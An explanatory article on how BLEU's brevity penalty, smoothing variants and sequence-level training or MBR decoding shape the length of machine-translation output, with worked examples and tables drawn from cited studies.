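# Output length and the BLEU brevity penalty in sequence-level training of translation systems

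## What are BLEU, its brevity penalty and sequence-level training?

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is an automatic score for machine translation. It measures how much of a system's output also appears in a human translation of the same text. It penalizes missing words only indirectly, through a brevity penalty that lowers the score when the output is too short. Developers also use sequence-level training to raise a system's BLEU. Because BLEU rewards correct words but only partly penalizes missing ones, this training may lead a system to leave words out.

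In measurements of real systems, training on BLEU has shortened the output of some and lengthened that of others. These results are hard to interpret, partly because beam search, the usual procedure for generating a translation, shortens output for reasons unrelated to BLEU.

### The score and its length penalty

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002, in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, as a cheap substitute for human judges. BLEU compares a system's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. N-gram precision is the share of the output's n-grams (sequences of n words in a row) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" once, this cap lowers the one-word precision of the output "the the the the the"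 from 1 to one fifth.

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the capped n-gram precision, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, so the formula penalizes surplus words only through lower precision. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, write the same penalty in terms of the length ratio, $c/r$, which most experiments on output length report. At a ratio of 0.9 the penalty multiplies the score by 0.89, at 0.8 by 0.78, and at 0.5 by 0.37. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100, so "30 BLEU" means 0.30.

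Every $p_n$ is a fraction of the output, so a word that the system never produced lowers none of them. The natural remedy would be a recall term, the share of the reference that the output recovers. Papineni and colleagues left recall out because they wanted to allow several references for one source sentence, each with its own choice of words, and a good translation uses only one of the alternatives. BLEU replaces recall with the brevity penalty, which is crude because it depends only on the number of words, so an output that drops the main verb gets the same BP as one that drops an article.

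Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report on Monday morning", which has nine words. One system stops early and produces "the committee will publish its report". All its n-grams match, so every precision is 1 and BLEU equals the brevity penalty, $e^{1-9/6}$, or about 0.61. Another system translates the whole sentence but uses the synonym "release" instead of "publish". Because of that one word, two of the eight word pairs, three of the seven triples and four of the six four-word sequences don't match, and BLEU is about 0.60. The truncated translation therefore scores slightly higher than the complete one, even though it leaves out the date. The example is contrived, since the first six words of a real system's output may not all match the reference.

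Google's engineers thought BLEU unsuitable for single sentences, so they trained on a replacement called GLEU, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller. Because it measures recall directly, it reverses the order of the two outputs, giving the truncated one 0.60 and the complete one 0.67.

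### One sentence or a whole test set

Corpus-level BLEU adds up the match counts and lengths of all the sentences in a test set and applies the formula once. Sentence-level BLEU applies the formula to each sentence alone, which can give very different results. In a third output for the committee sentence, "the committee will release its report", five of the six words match, but all three four-word sequences contain "release", so $p_4$ is zero. Because a geometric mean is zero when any of its terms is zero, this output gets a sentence-level BLEU of zero, the same as an output with no matching words.

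BLEU is zero when a translation has no four-word match with the reference. This hardly ever matters over a whole test set, because some sentence will contain such a match, as Chen and Cherry (2014) point out in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. Single sentences need smoothing, a change to the counts that keeps the score above zero. Chen and Cherry checked how well sentence-level BLEU agreed with human judges who had compared two systems' translations of the same sentence. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, unsmoothed BLEU reached 0.165 for translation into English, and seven forms of smoothing reached between 0.224 and 0.236. Smoothing clearly improved agreement, but it was still weak, which matters when a training method optimizes the sentence-level score.

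Training mostly has to use sentence-level BLEU, because each training step works on a batch of outputs and needs separate scores to determine which of them to encourage. Filipek (2025) presents *TensorBLEU*, a fast implementation of BLEU for use during training, and argues that a single score for the whole batch gives only a weak, averaged signal.

### From likelihood to BLEU

Ordinary training does not involve BLEU at all. A translation model generates its output word by word, and the log-probability of a whole translation is a sum over the words:

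$$\log P(y\mid x;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x;\theta)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ the translation, $y_t$ its word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the words before that position, $T$ the number of words and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The last "word" is the end-of-sentence token, a symbol that stops the output. Maximum likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this sum for the references in the training data. The model therefore learns where to stop as it learns everything else, by predicting the next symbol of a human translation, and no separate term governs length.

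Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, raised two objections to word-level training. First, the model continues human text during training but has to continue its own output in use, including any errors, a mismatch they called exposure bias. Second, the loss is computed on single words, while researchers judge the whole output with a score such as BLEU. Sequence-level training addresses both problems by having the model generate complete translations and using the score of each as the training signal. BLEU has no useful gradient because it depends on counts of discrete words, but its expected value over the model's outputs does, because this value changes smoothly as probability shifts from one output to another.

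Minimum risk training (MRT) is one way to use this. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) brought it from older statistical systems to neural ones in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. It minimises

$$\tilde{R}(\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\sum_{y\in\mathcal{C}_s}\frac{P(y\mid x^{(s)};\theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{C}_s}P(y'\mid x^{(s)};\theta)^{\alpha}}\;\Delta(y,y^{(s)})$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the risk, $S$ is the number of training pairs, $x^{(s)}$ and $y^{(s)}$ are the source and reference of pair $s$, and $\mathcal{C}_s$ is a set of candidate translations. The fraction is the probability of candidate $y$ rescaled so that the candidates' shares sum to 1; $y'$ runs over the same set, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the shares favour the most probable candidates. $\Delta$ is the loss, by default the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU. Shen and colleagues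 put the reference itself into the candidate set and then sampled up to 100 outputs from the model.

In one example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk, or expected loss, of −0.50. Shifting probability toward the best candidate, to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the risk to −0.83.

Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, work on the expectation over all possible outputs. They maximise

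$$J(\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\sum_{y}P(y\mid x^{(s)};\theta)\,\bigl[B(y,y^{(s)})-b\bigr]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward above the baseline, $B$ is the reward, here sentence-level BLEU, $b$ is the baseline, and the other symbols are as before. Nobody can enumerate every possible output, so the method samples one, raises its probability if its reward exceeds $b$, and lowers it if the reward falls short, in both cases in proportion to the difference. The baseline does not move the maximum, but it makes the estimate from a single sample less noisy. Google's engineers set it to the mean reward of 15 samples. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used a running average of past rewards.

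In practice, both methods start from a model already trained by maximum likelihood. Ranzato and colleagues never got the plain policy gradient to converge from a random start, because random strings of words almost never receive any reward. Sequence-level training therefore modifies length tendencies the model has already learned.

Researchers disagreed for a while about how much the reward influences what a system learns. Leshem Choshen and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving every output the same reward improved BLEU about as much as using a real one. If that were generally true, the shape of BLEU would be an unlikely explanation for anything a trained system does. Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test on a model that had to adapt from news to transcribed talks. A constant reward gained 0.09 BLEU on average, and only after they had cut the learning rate. With BLEU as the reward,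 a policy gradient with a baseline raised the score from 20.4 to 24.5, and minimum risk training (MRT) raised it to 27.1. On talks that resembled the model's original training data, the gains were about half a point, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little difference.

In two studies that compared rewards, models scored best on the metric they were trained on. Ranzato and colleagues trained one headline-writing model on BLEU and another on ROUGE-2, which measures recall of word pairs. The BLEU-trained model scored 9.3 BLEU and the ROUGE-trained model 5.8, and the order was reversed on ROUGE. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model that answers spoken questions. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of the others, though the BLEU reward gave the best results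 on average.

GRPO, the method in that title, is a newer policy-gradient method that samples a group of outputs for each source and compares their rewards. BLEU is still used with it. The reward in *Better Literary Translation* (2026) is the sum of a learned quality score (typically between −3 and 3), a penalty for malformed output, and 0.05 times BLEU on the 100-point scale. The BLEU term can contribute up to 5 points, although it will rarely differ by nearly that much between translations of the same passage.

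### Short output from beam search alone

A trained model still needs a procedure for choosing its output. Beam search builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size. Each term in the log-probability sum given above is the logarithm of a number below 1 and therefore negative, so every added word lowers the total. This favors short translations over long ones when the search compares finished translations.

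*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates this with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation, which consists of the end-of-sentence token alone, has a log-probability of −10.1. The correct translation falls below that by the third step. A narrow beam still finds a proper translation, but only because the empty one ranks 622nd at the first step and the search discards it. A wide enough beam keeps the empty translation, which then outscores the correct one.

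They measured the effect in four systems, none of which had trained on BLEU:

| Language pair | Beam size | Length ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 10 → 75 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 29.6 → 28.2 |
| Russian–English | 10 → 1000 | 0.90 → 0.31 | 24.9 → 3.7 |
| French–English | 10 → 200 | 0.94 → 0.64 | 30.0 → 19.4 |
| English–French | 10 → 200 | 1.03 → 0.92 | 25.8 → 24.3 |

At a beam size of 1000, 37.3% of the Russian–English outputs were empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. The length ratio over the whole set was 0.06, compared with 1.00 for the same model with a beam size of 10.

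So the bias is in the model's probabilities, and how much of it reaches the output depends on the search. At ordinary beam sizes, the effect ranges from none in Stahlberg and Byrne's system to the 0.87 that Yang and colleagues found for Chinese–English with a beam of 5. Because it varies this much, there is no standard amount to subtract before attributing short output to BLEU.

Developers can correct overly short output with length normalisation, which divides a translation's log-probability by its number of words, or with a word reward, which adds a constant for each word. A tuned word reward raised the length ratio of Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system from 0.90 to 0.98 at beam 10, and from 0.31 to 1.02 at beam 1000. In their French–English system at beam 10, both methods scored 32.8 on METEOR, another automatic metric, but length normalisation scored 30.7 BLEU and the word reward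 29.4. Normalisation produced shorter output, with a length ratio of 0.97 against 1.03, and Murray and Chiang attribute the BLEU gap to the metric's slight bias towards shorter translations.

A fair test of BLEU training therefore compares the same model before and after that training, with the same beam size and length correction. Even that may not completely separate the two causes. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer widened the beam from 5 to 50 on the talks, their starting model lost 0.24 BLEU and the MRT model lost only 0.05. The smaller loss may mean that MRT had weakened the bias towards short output, though they did not report lengths. If so, training on BLEU could lengthen a system's translations even when shorter ones would score higher.

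## At what output length does BLEU pay best?

A system that could predict the reference word for word would score highest by outputting all of it. Length becomes a real choice only when some of the words won't match, as happens with every actual system. The length that gives the highest BLEU then depends on which words the system would add or drop, and most of the answer can be calculated from the formula without measuring a system.

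### Cutting words that don't match

Take the ten-word reference "the museum will open its new wing to visitors tomorrow", and a system that produces "the museum will open its new wing for guests soon". The first seven words match and the last three don't. This is the unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU of the full output and of versions that stop earlier:

| Words kept | Precisions, one to four words | Geometric mean | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
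|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7/10, 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 | 0.639 | 1 | 0.639 |
| 9 | 7/9, 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.650 |
| 8 | 7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 | 0.841 | 0.779 | 0.655 |
| 7 | all 1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 6 | all 1 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

The eight-word version, "the museum will open its new wing for", scores best although it is ungrammatical. The seven-word version is grammatical and still scores higher than the full translation, even though it omits who may come and when. Each of the first three cuts removes an unmatched word, which raises precision but lowers the brevity-penalty factor. For the first two cuts, the gain in precision outweighs the penalty. The fourth cut removes "wing", which did match, so precision does not improve and the score falls by a fifth.

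The amounts at stake are small. Going from ten words to eight raises the score by 2.5%, and smoothing alters even that.

### What one more unmatched word is worth

The same calculation works for any output. In logarithms, BLEU is a sum:

$$\log\text{BLEU}=\min\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{c}\right)+\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n$$

Add one word that belongs to no matching n-gram. The match counts stay where they were, while the number of n-grams of each order rises by one, from $c-n+1$ to $c-n+2$. The four precisions therefore shrink by the factors $c/(c+1)$, $(c-1)/c$, $(c-2)/(c-1)$ and $(c-3)/(c-2)$, whose product is simply $(c-3)/(c+1)$. If the output is still shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty also relaxes. The total change is

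$$\Delta\log\text{BLEU}=\frac14\log\frac{c-3}{c+1}+\frac{r}{c(c+1)}$$

and the second term disappears once $c$ has reached $r$. The match counts have dropped out, so an unmatched word changes the score of a good translation and a bad one by the same percentage, provided the score isn't zero. For a reference of 20 words:

| Length before → after | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|
| 17 → 18 | +0.3% |
| 18 → 19 | −0.1% |
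| 19 → 20 | −0.3% |
| 20 → 21 | −5.1% |

For references of 10, 20 and 40 words, padding an output with unmatched words raises BLEU until the output is about two words short of the reference. The score is almost flat around that point, so an output one word short loses practically nothing, but the first unmatched word beyond the reference length lowers the score more than fifteen times as much as the word before it.

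Deleting an unmatched word loses no matches, wherever the word stands in the sentence, because no matching n-gram contains it. In the committee example, deleting the synonym "release" from the complete translation raises its score from about 0.60 to 0.61, even though the sentence loses its main verb.

Papineni and colleagues considered the loss of precision a sufficient penalty for surplus words. That is true above the reference length, where surplus words make the score fall steeply. Below it, they also ease the brevity penalty, which nearly cancels the loss of precision, so the score stays almost flat. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, suspected a similar imbalance when they looked for the cause of short output in older statistical systems. They reasoned that if each sentence is safer a little short than a little long, small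 shortfalls will add up over a whole corpus.

### When the reference length is unknown

A system writing a translation doesn't know the reference or which words will go unmatched, though both have been treated as known so far. Two translators would translate the same sentence in different words and at different lengths, so the most a system can do is pick the output with the highest average score over the plausible references.

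To keep the algebra short, suppose BLEU used only one n-gram order. Let $p$ be the precision of the output so far and $q$ the probability that the next word matches. Adding that word changes the logarithm of precision by about $(q/p-1)/c$. If the output is shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty contributes another $r/c^2$, which is roughly $1/c$ when the two lengths are close. So the word gains about $(q/p)/c$ when the output is still short, and loses about $(1-q/p)/c$ when it isn't. Averaged over the plausible references, this gives

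$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\text{BLEU}\right]\approx\frac1c\left[\frac{q}{p}-F(c)\right]$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of plausible references with at most $c$ words, in other words the references that the lengthened output would exceed. Adding words pays until that share reaches $q/p$. To first order, then, the best length is the one at which the share of plausible references shorter than the output equals $q/p$, the match rate of the marginal words divided by the average precision.

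Suppose reference lengths from 17 to 23 words are equally likely and $q/p$ is 0.3. An output of 19 words exceeds two of the seven lengths, a share of 0.29, and one more word would raise the share to 0.43. So the best length is 19, one word below the mean reference length. It rises to 20 when the ratio is 0.5, and to 23, the longest reference length, when the ratio is 0.9.

I find the last figure the most useful one, because it contradicts the usual summary that BLEU likes short output.

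Output shorter than the median reference length scores higher on BLEU only when additional words would match the references less than half as often as the average word. When they would match more often than that, longer output scores higher.

The rule is approximate because it uses one n-gram order, treats match rates as independent of reference length, and maximises the expected logarithm of the score, whereas training maximises the expected score. None of these approximations changes the best length in the example, which is still 19 with all four orders, each at a ratio of 0.3, or with the average taken over the score instead of its logarithm. With four orders, $q/p$ becomes the average of four ratios, which is probably lower, because a new word that matches when its neighbours don't adds a match at the first order but none at the other three.

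The best guess often depends on the scoring rule. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates this with plausible answers that form two clusters on a line. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, which lies in the gap between the clusters. Under a score that credits only close neighbours, the best guess is the peak of the larger cluster. BLEU has different slopes on either side of the reference length, so the best guess for length is a quantile of the plausible reference lengths.

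When a sentence has several references, BLEU uses the reference length closest to the output's length. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, so an output of 12 or 13 words gets no brevity penalty. An output of 14 words is closest to the 15-word reference, so its score is multiplied by a brevity penalty of 0.93. A fourteenth word that matches nothing therefore lowers the score through both the precision and the brevity penalty.

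### A test without any training

Arithmetic cannot supply $q/p$ for a real system. One way to see where the best length falls in practice is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the output with the best expected score from a model that has never trained on BLEU. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, describe the usual procedure. The system samples $N$ translations $s_1,\dots,s_N$ at random from the model, treats each as a stand-in for the unknown reference, and outputs

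$$y^{*}=\underset{h\in\{s_1,\dots,s_N\}}{\arg\max}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(h,s_j)$$

where $u$, the utility, is the metric to maximise. The winner is the sample that agrees best, on that metric, with all the others.

MBR also separates BLEU's effect on length from the beam-search effect. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a translation's expected utility is its probability. MBR then picks the most probable translation, which Stahlberg and Byrne found to be empty for about half of their sentences. With BLEU as the utility, an empty output scores zero against every sample that contains a word, so MBR won't pick it, and if the output is still short, there must be another cause.

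Müller and Sennrich (2021) ran this experiment in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained standard translation models by maximum likelihood on four language pairs, from 70,000 sentence pairs for Belarusian–Russian to 47 million for German–French, and tested them on sentences held out from the same data. They drew 100 samples per sentence and tried various metrics as the utility, including BLEU, METEOR (which weights recall more heavily than precision) and several versions of chrF (which compares sequences of characters). The number after chrF is the weight on recall relative to precision, so 1 weights them equally and higher numbers favour recall.

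Mean output lengths, in tokens, were as follows:

| | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single samples | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, length-normalised | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| Beam search, not normalised | 11.21 | 13.62 | 8.20 | 19.08 |
| MBR with chrF-0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
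| MBR with BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF-1 | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |
| MBR with METEOR | 12.23 | 15.29 | 8.26 | 20.38 |
| MBR with chrF-2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF-3 | 13.01 | 16.92 | 8.45 | 21.93 |
| MBR with symmetric BLEU | 11.51 | 14.34 | 8.19 | 19.53 |
| MBR with symmetric METEOR | 11.47 | 14.12 | 8.20 | 19.40 |

The single samples are the fair baseline for MBR because they serve as its references. MBR with BLEU produced shorter output than the samples in all four language pairs, by 1.3% for Belarusian–Russian, about 2% for Danish–Esperanto and German–French, and 4.9% for Azerbaijani–English. The table uses a smoothed version of BLEU, and the three other versions Müller and Sennrich tried gave similar lengths.

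The direction agrees with the rule for uncertain lengths if the marginal words matched less than half as often as the average word. That condition seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Müller and Sennrich report means, while the rule concerns quantiles, and a few very long samples can raise the mean well above the median. MBR also has to choose among the samples drawn. Longer random samples have more chances to contain errors, so the samples that agree best with the rest may tend to be shorter whatever the metric.

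### Precision against recall

The metric clearly matters, though, because other utilities had the opposite effect on the same models' output length. chrF-2 produced output longer than the samples in every pair, by 4.5% for German–French, and chrF-0.5 produced the shortest output of all. Müller and Sennrich conclude that MBR inherits the length bias of its utility. They also write that METEOR and chrF-2 overshoot the true length, but in their figures both fell short of the references for Belarusian–Russian, as did METEOR for Azerbaijani–English.

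A short calculation accounts for the ordering. chrF is an F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. For $m$ matches it has the form

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{c+\beta^2 r}$$

where $\beta$ is the number in the metric's name. One more unit of output raises this score if its chance of matching exceeds $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. The threshold is 80% of the current score for chrF-0.5, 50% for chrF-1, 20% for chrF-2 and 10% for chrF-3. The more a metric weights recall, the more doubtful the words it pays a system to include. (The real chrF averages over character sequences of several lengths, so these percentages are approximate.)

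Although BLEU has no recall term, its threshold at the median reference length is also one half, so adding a word raises the score if that word matches more than half as often as the average word. BLEU and chrF-1 should therefore lead to similar output lengths, and they did, with 19.55 and 19.40 tokens for German–French and 8.18 each for Belarusian–Russian. Near the reference length, the brevity penalty has roughly the same effect as a recall term weighted equally with precision, except that any added word reduces the penalty, whether or not it matches the reference.

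Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the length bias by making each metric symmetric. They scored each pair of samples twice, with each sample in turn as the reference, and took the harmonic mean of the two scores. The output was still shorter than the references in all four language pairs. For chrF, this change could not have helped, because swapping output and reference swaps precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of $F_\beta$ and its swapped version is exactly $F_1$. Symmetric chrF-2 and symmetric chrF-3 therefore both equal chrF-1, and their mean lengths are identical to those of chrF-1 in all four language pairs. Weighting precision and recall equally still leaves a threshold of one half, and doubtful words fall below it.

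Eikema and Aziz compared utilities by score and didn't report output lengths. For English–German, MBR with sentence-level BLEU reached 37.5 BLEU and 55.9 METEOR, and MBR with METEOR reached 33.4 BLEU and 57.8 METEOR. Length probably explains some of the 4.1-point gap in BLEU, because a recall-weighted metric like METEOR selects longer output, and BLEU penalizes the extra words. MBR now mostly uses metrics based on neural networks instead. Eikema and colleagues name BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore as the typical utilities, and the thresholds above don't apply to them.

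### The ideal target of minimum risk training

MBR decoding with BLEU bears on training because both have the same kind of optimum. For one source sentence $x$, let $\bar B(y)$ be the average sentence-level BLEU of output $y$ over the references that human translators might write. The expected reward of a model is

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x;\theta)\,\bar B(y)$$

This is a weighted average of the values $\bar B(y)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best model therefore puts all its probability on the single output with the highest expected BLEU. In the three-candidate example of Shen and colleagues, the risk reaches its minimum of −1.0 when the other two candidates have zero probability. Under maximum likelihood training, the best model instead reproduces the full distribution of human translations, including their lengths.

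An average over references matters even though a training pair normally contains only one. A model shares its parameters across millions of sentences and cannot memorise a separate answer for each. Similar sentences have references of different lengths and wordings, so training favours outputs that score well across them.

If training came close to this target, the same reward could lengthen one system's translations and shorten another's, depending on their length before training. In Müller and Sennrich's German–French system, MBR with BLEU produced outputs averaging 19.55 tokens. These were longer than the outputs of beam search without normalisation (19.08), shorter than single samples (19.99), and about the same length as the outputs of normalised beam search (19.62). Nakov and colleagues mention in passing that MBR decoding made the output of their statistical systems slightly longer.

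The analogy is limited because MBR averages over the model's own samples, whereas MRT scores against human references. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) defines one optimum under the distribution of human references and another under the model's distribution, which serves as a substitute because the human distribution is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that few studies have examined whether the model is a good substitute. Müller and Sennrich's samples were between 1% and 2.5% shorter than the references, so the true target length for MRT is probably a little longer than their MBR output.

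In practice, training may also stop well short of the target. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that the common form of MRT does not maximise the expected reward and can settle at points that are not even local maxima. The plain policy gradient does increase the expected reward, but slowly. When they simulated a single word choice from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the token with the highest reward became the most probable after 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most probable. The end-of-sentence token is trained in the same way as any other, so this kind of training should change a translation's length most easily at positions where stopping and continuing were already close in probability.

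## How does smoothing change which lengths pay?

Every version of the museum output contains a long run of matching words, so none of its precisions is zero. When an output has no four-word match, smoothing keeps its score above zero and also determines which lengths score best among such outputs. Some forms of smoothing also change the scores of outputs whose precisions are all above zero.

### The main forms

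Let $m_n$ be the number of n-grams in the output that match the reference and $h_n$ the total number in the output, so unsmoothed precision is $m_n/h_n$. The table below lists the main ways to smooth these counts. Chen and Cherry compared three of them: the floor, exponential decay, and the add-one version that leaves single-word counts unchanged.

| Form | Smoothed precision | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
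| Add-one on all orders (BLEU+1) | $(m_n+1)/(h_n+1)$ | every order |
| Add-one, single words left alone | $(m_n+1)/(h_n+1)$ | two words and up |
| Add-k | $(m_n+k)/(h_n+k)$ | usually two words and up |
| Floor | $\varepsilon/h_n$ | orders with no match |
| Exponential decay | $1/(2^{j}h_n)$ | the $j$-th order with no match |

*ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) introduced the version of smoothing that leaves single-word counts unchanged, so an output with no correct words still scores zero. BLEU+1 smooths those counts too and is never zero. Its scores for short sentences can be generous. For example, four wrong words score 0.30 against a four-word reference.

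Exponential decay comes from the official scoring script of NIST, the US standards institute. If an output has no three-word or four-word match, the script counts half a match for three words and a quarter for four. For the floor, Chen and Cherry chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ because it gave the scores that agreed best with human judges on their development data.

Floor and exponential-decay smoothing change an output's score only if it has no matches for some n-gram order. Adding a constant to the n-gram counts changes nearly every output's score.

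### What the software does

The two Python packages that researchers most often use for BLEU have different smoothing defaults. sacreBLEU, which is made for scoring translations, uses exponential decay by default. Users can instead choose a floor (0.1 by default), add-k (1 by default, and never applied to single words) or no smoothing, according to its *bleu.py*. An output with no matching words scores zero under all four options.

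NLTK, a general text-processing toolkit, doesn't smooth by default. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, replaces a zero precision with the smallest positive normal floating-point number, which makes the score less than $10^{-76}$, and issues a warning. The toolkit offers Chen and Cherry's smoothing methods as options.

By default, sacreBLEU gives a score of zero to any output of fewer than four words, even a perfect one, because it contains no four-word sequence. Against the reference "good morning", the output "good morning" scores 0 and "good morning to you" scores 0.32. A setting called effective order fixes this by ignoring sequence lengths that the output is too short to contain. sacreBLEU recommends the setting for single sentences but leaves it off by default, so training on the default score rewards padding in very short translations.

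Companies have also offered BLEU as a ready-made reward in reinforcement fine-tuning, a service in which customers train a hosted model on a score of their choice. OpenAI's *Graders* and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* both list BLEU among their text-similarity scores, but neither document states the smoothing method or describes a setting for it. Customers who need to know the method can write their own scoring function using NLTK, which both services include in the environment that runs it. In a separate Microsoft evaluation library, *BLEUEvaluator.cs* uses a variant of exponential decay that Chen and Cherry designed, but the training service may use a different method.

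OpenAI's service is closing. According to OpenAI, its remaining fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Does BLEU+1 make shortness cheap?

Nakov and colleagues proposed that statistical systems tuned on BLEU+1 produce short output because adding one to the counts raises precision but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore carries less weight relative to precision than in BLEU, and a system can gain by keeping its output short if that raises precision further.

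The museum example gives the opposite result. Its reference has ten words, and the output matches the first seven and misses the last three:

| Words kept | Plain BLEU | BLEU+1 | Lin and Och's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 8 | 0.655 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| 9 | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.679 | 0.672 |

Plain BLEU is highest at eight words, and both add-one versions are highest at nine. Under BLEU+1, the full output scores nearly as high as the best one. Smoothing with a floor or exponential decay would leave the plain BLEU scores unchanged.

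Smoothing moves the best length only if the percentage by which it raises precision varies with length. Here BLEU+1 raises the geometric mean of the precisions by 6% at ten words but leaves it unchanged at seven, where precision is already perfect. In general, an unmatched word multiplies the product of the four precisions by $(c-3)/(c+1)$ in plain BLEU and by $(c-2)/(c+2)$ in BLEU+1, where $c$ is the length before the word. The second fraction is larger, so an unmatched word reduces precision less under BLEU+1.

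Nakov and colleagues also write that add-one smoothing boosts short output more than long output with the same number of matches. In absolute terms the boost to one precision is

$$\frac{m+1}{h+1}-\frac{m}{h}=\frac{h-m}{h(h+1)}$$

which shrinks with each unmatched word only if fewer than half of the n-grams match. That is common for four-word sequences and less so for single words. In percentage terms, the boost always grows with length as long as there is at least one match.

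Their explanation works better when the extra words have some chance of matching. Suppose the next word adds a match at a given order with probability $q$. On average it changes the logarithm of that precision by about $q/m-1/h$ in plain BLEU and $q/(m+1)-1/(h+1)$ in BLEU+1. So smoothing makes a miss cheaper, but it also makes a match less valuable. The second effect is larger when

$$q>\frac{m(m+1)}{h(h+1)}\approx p^2$$

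where $p$ is the plain precision. If only a fifth of the four-word sequences match, a word needs just a 4% chance of completing another one for BLEU+1 to value it less than plain BLEU does.

BLEU+1 makes adding a word more attractive when the chance of a match is below a turning point, and less attractive when it is above. For a 20-word output with 12 matching words and 4 matching four-word sequences, the exact turning points are 38% for single words and 8% for four-word sequences. If the next word has a 30% chance of matching and a 12% chance of completing a four-word match, BLEU+1 slightly increases the single-word incentive to add it and reduces the four-word incentive. The reduction is more than three times the increase.

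This fits the earlier rule for uncertain reference lengths, under which adding words helps until the share of shorter references reaches $q/p$. Smoothing raises $p$ most where matches are rare, which lowers the ratio and with it the best length. With one match among 17 four-word sequences, BLEU+1 raises the precision from 0.06 to 0.11 and nearly halves the ratio at that order. BLEU+1 should therefore shorten the output of weak systems more than that of strong ones, and it may lengthen output when precision is high and the remaining words are mostly wrong.

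### When an order has no match

The explanation of Nakov and colleagues is clearest when an n-gram order has no matches. Plain BLEU is then zero at every length, but BLEU+1 gives that order a precision of $1/(h+1)$, which falls with every added word that doesn't produce a match.

The size of the smoothing constant hardly affects this pressure. With a floor, the precision goes from $\varepsilon/h$ to $\varepsilon/(h+1)$, and $\varepsilon$ cancels out of the percentage change. For a ten-word output without a four-word match, an eleventh word that produces no match lowers BLEU by 3.3% through this order, whether the floor is 0.1 or 0.001. Under BLEU+1 the loss is 2.9%. (Below the reference length, the easing of the brevity penalty offsets such losses, as it does in plain BLEU.)

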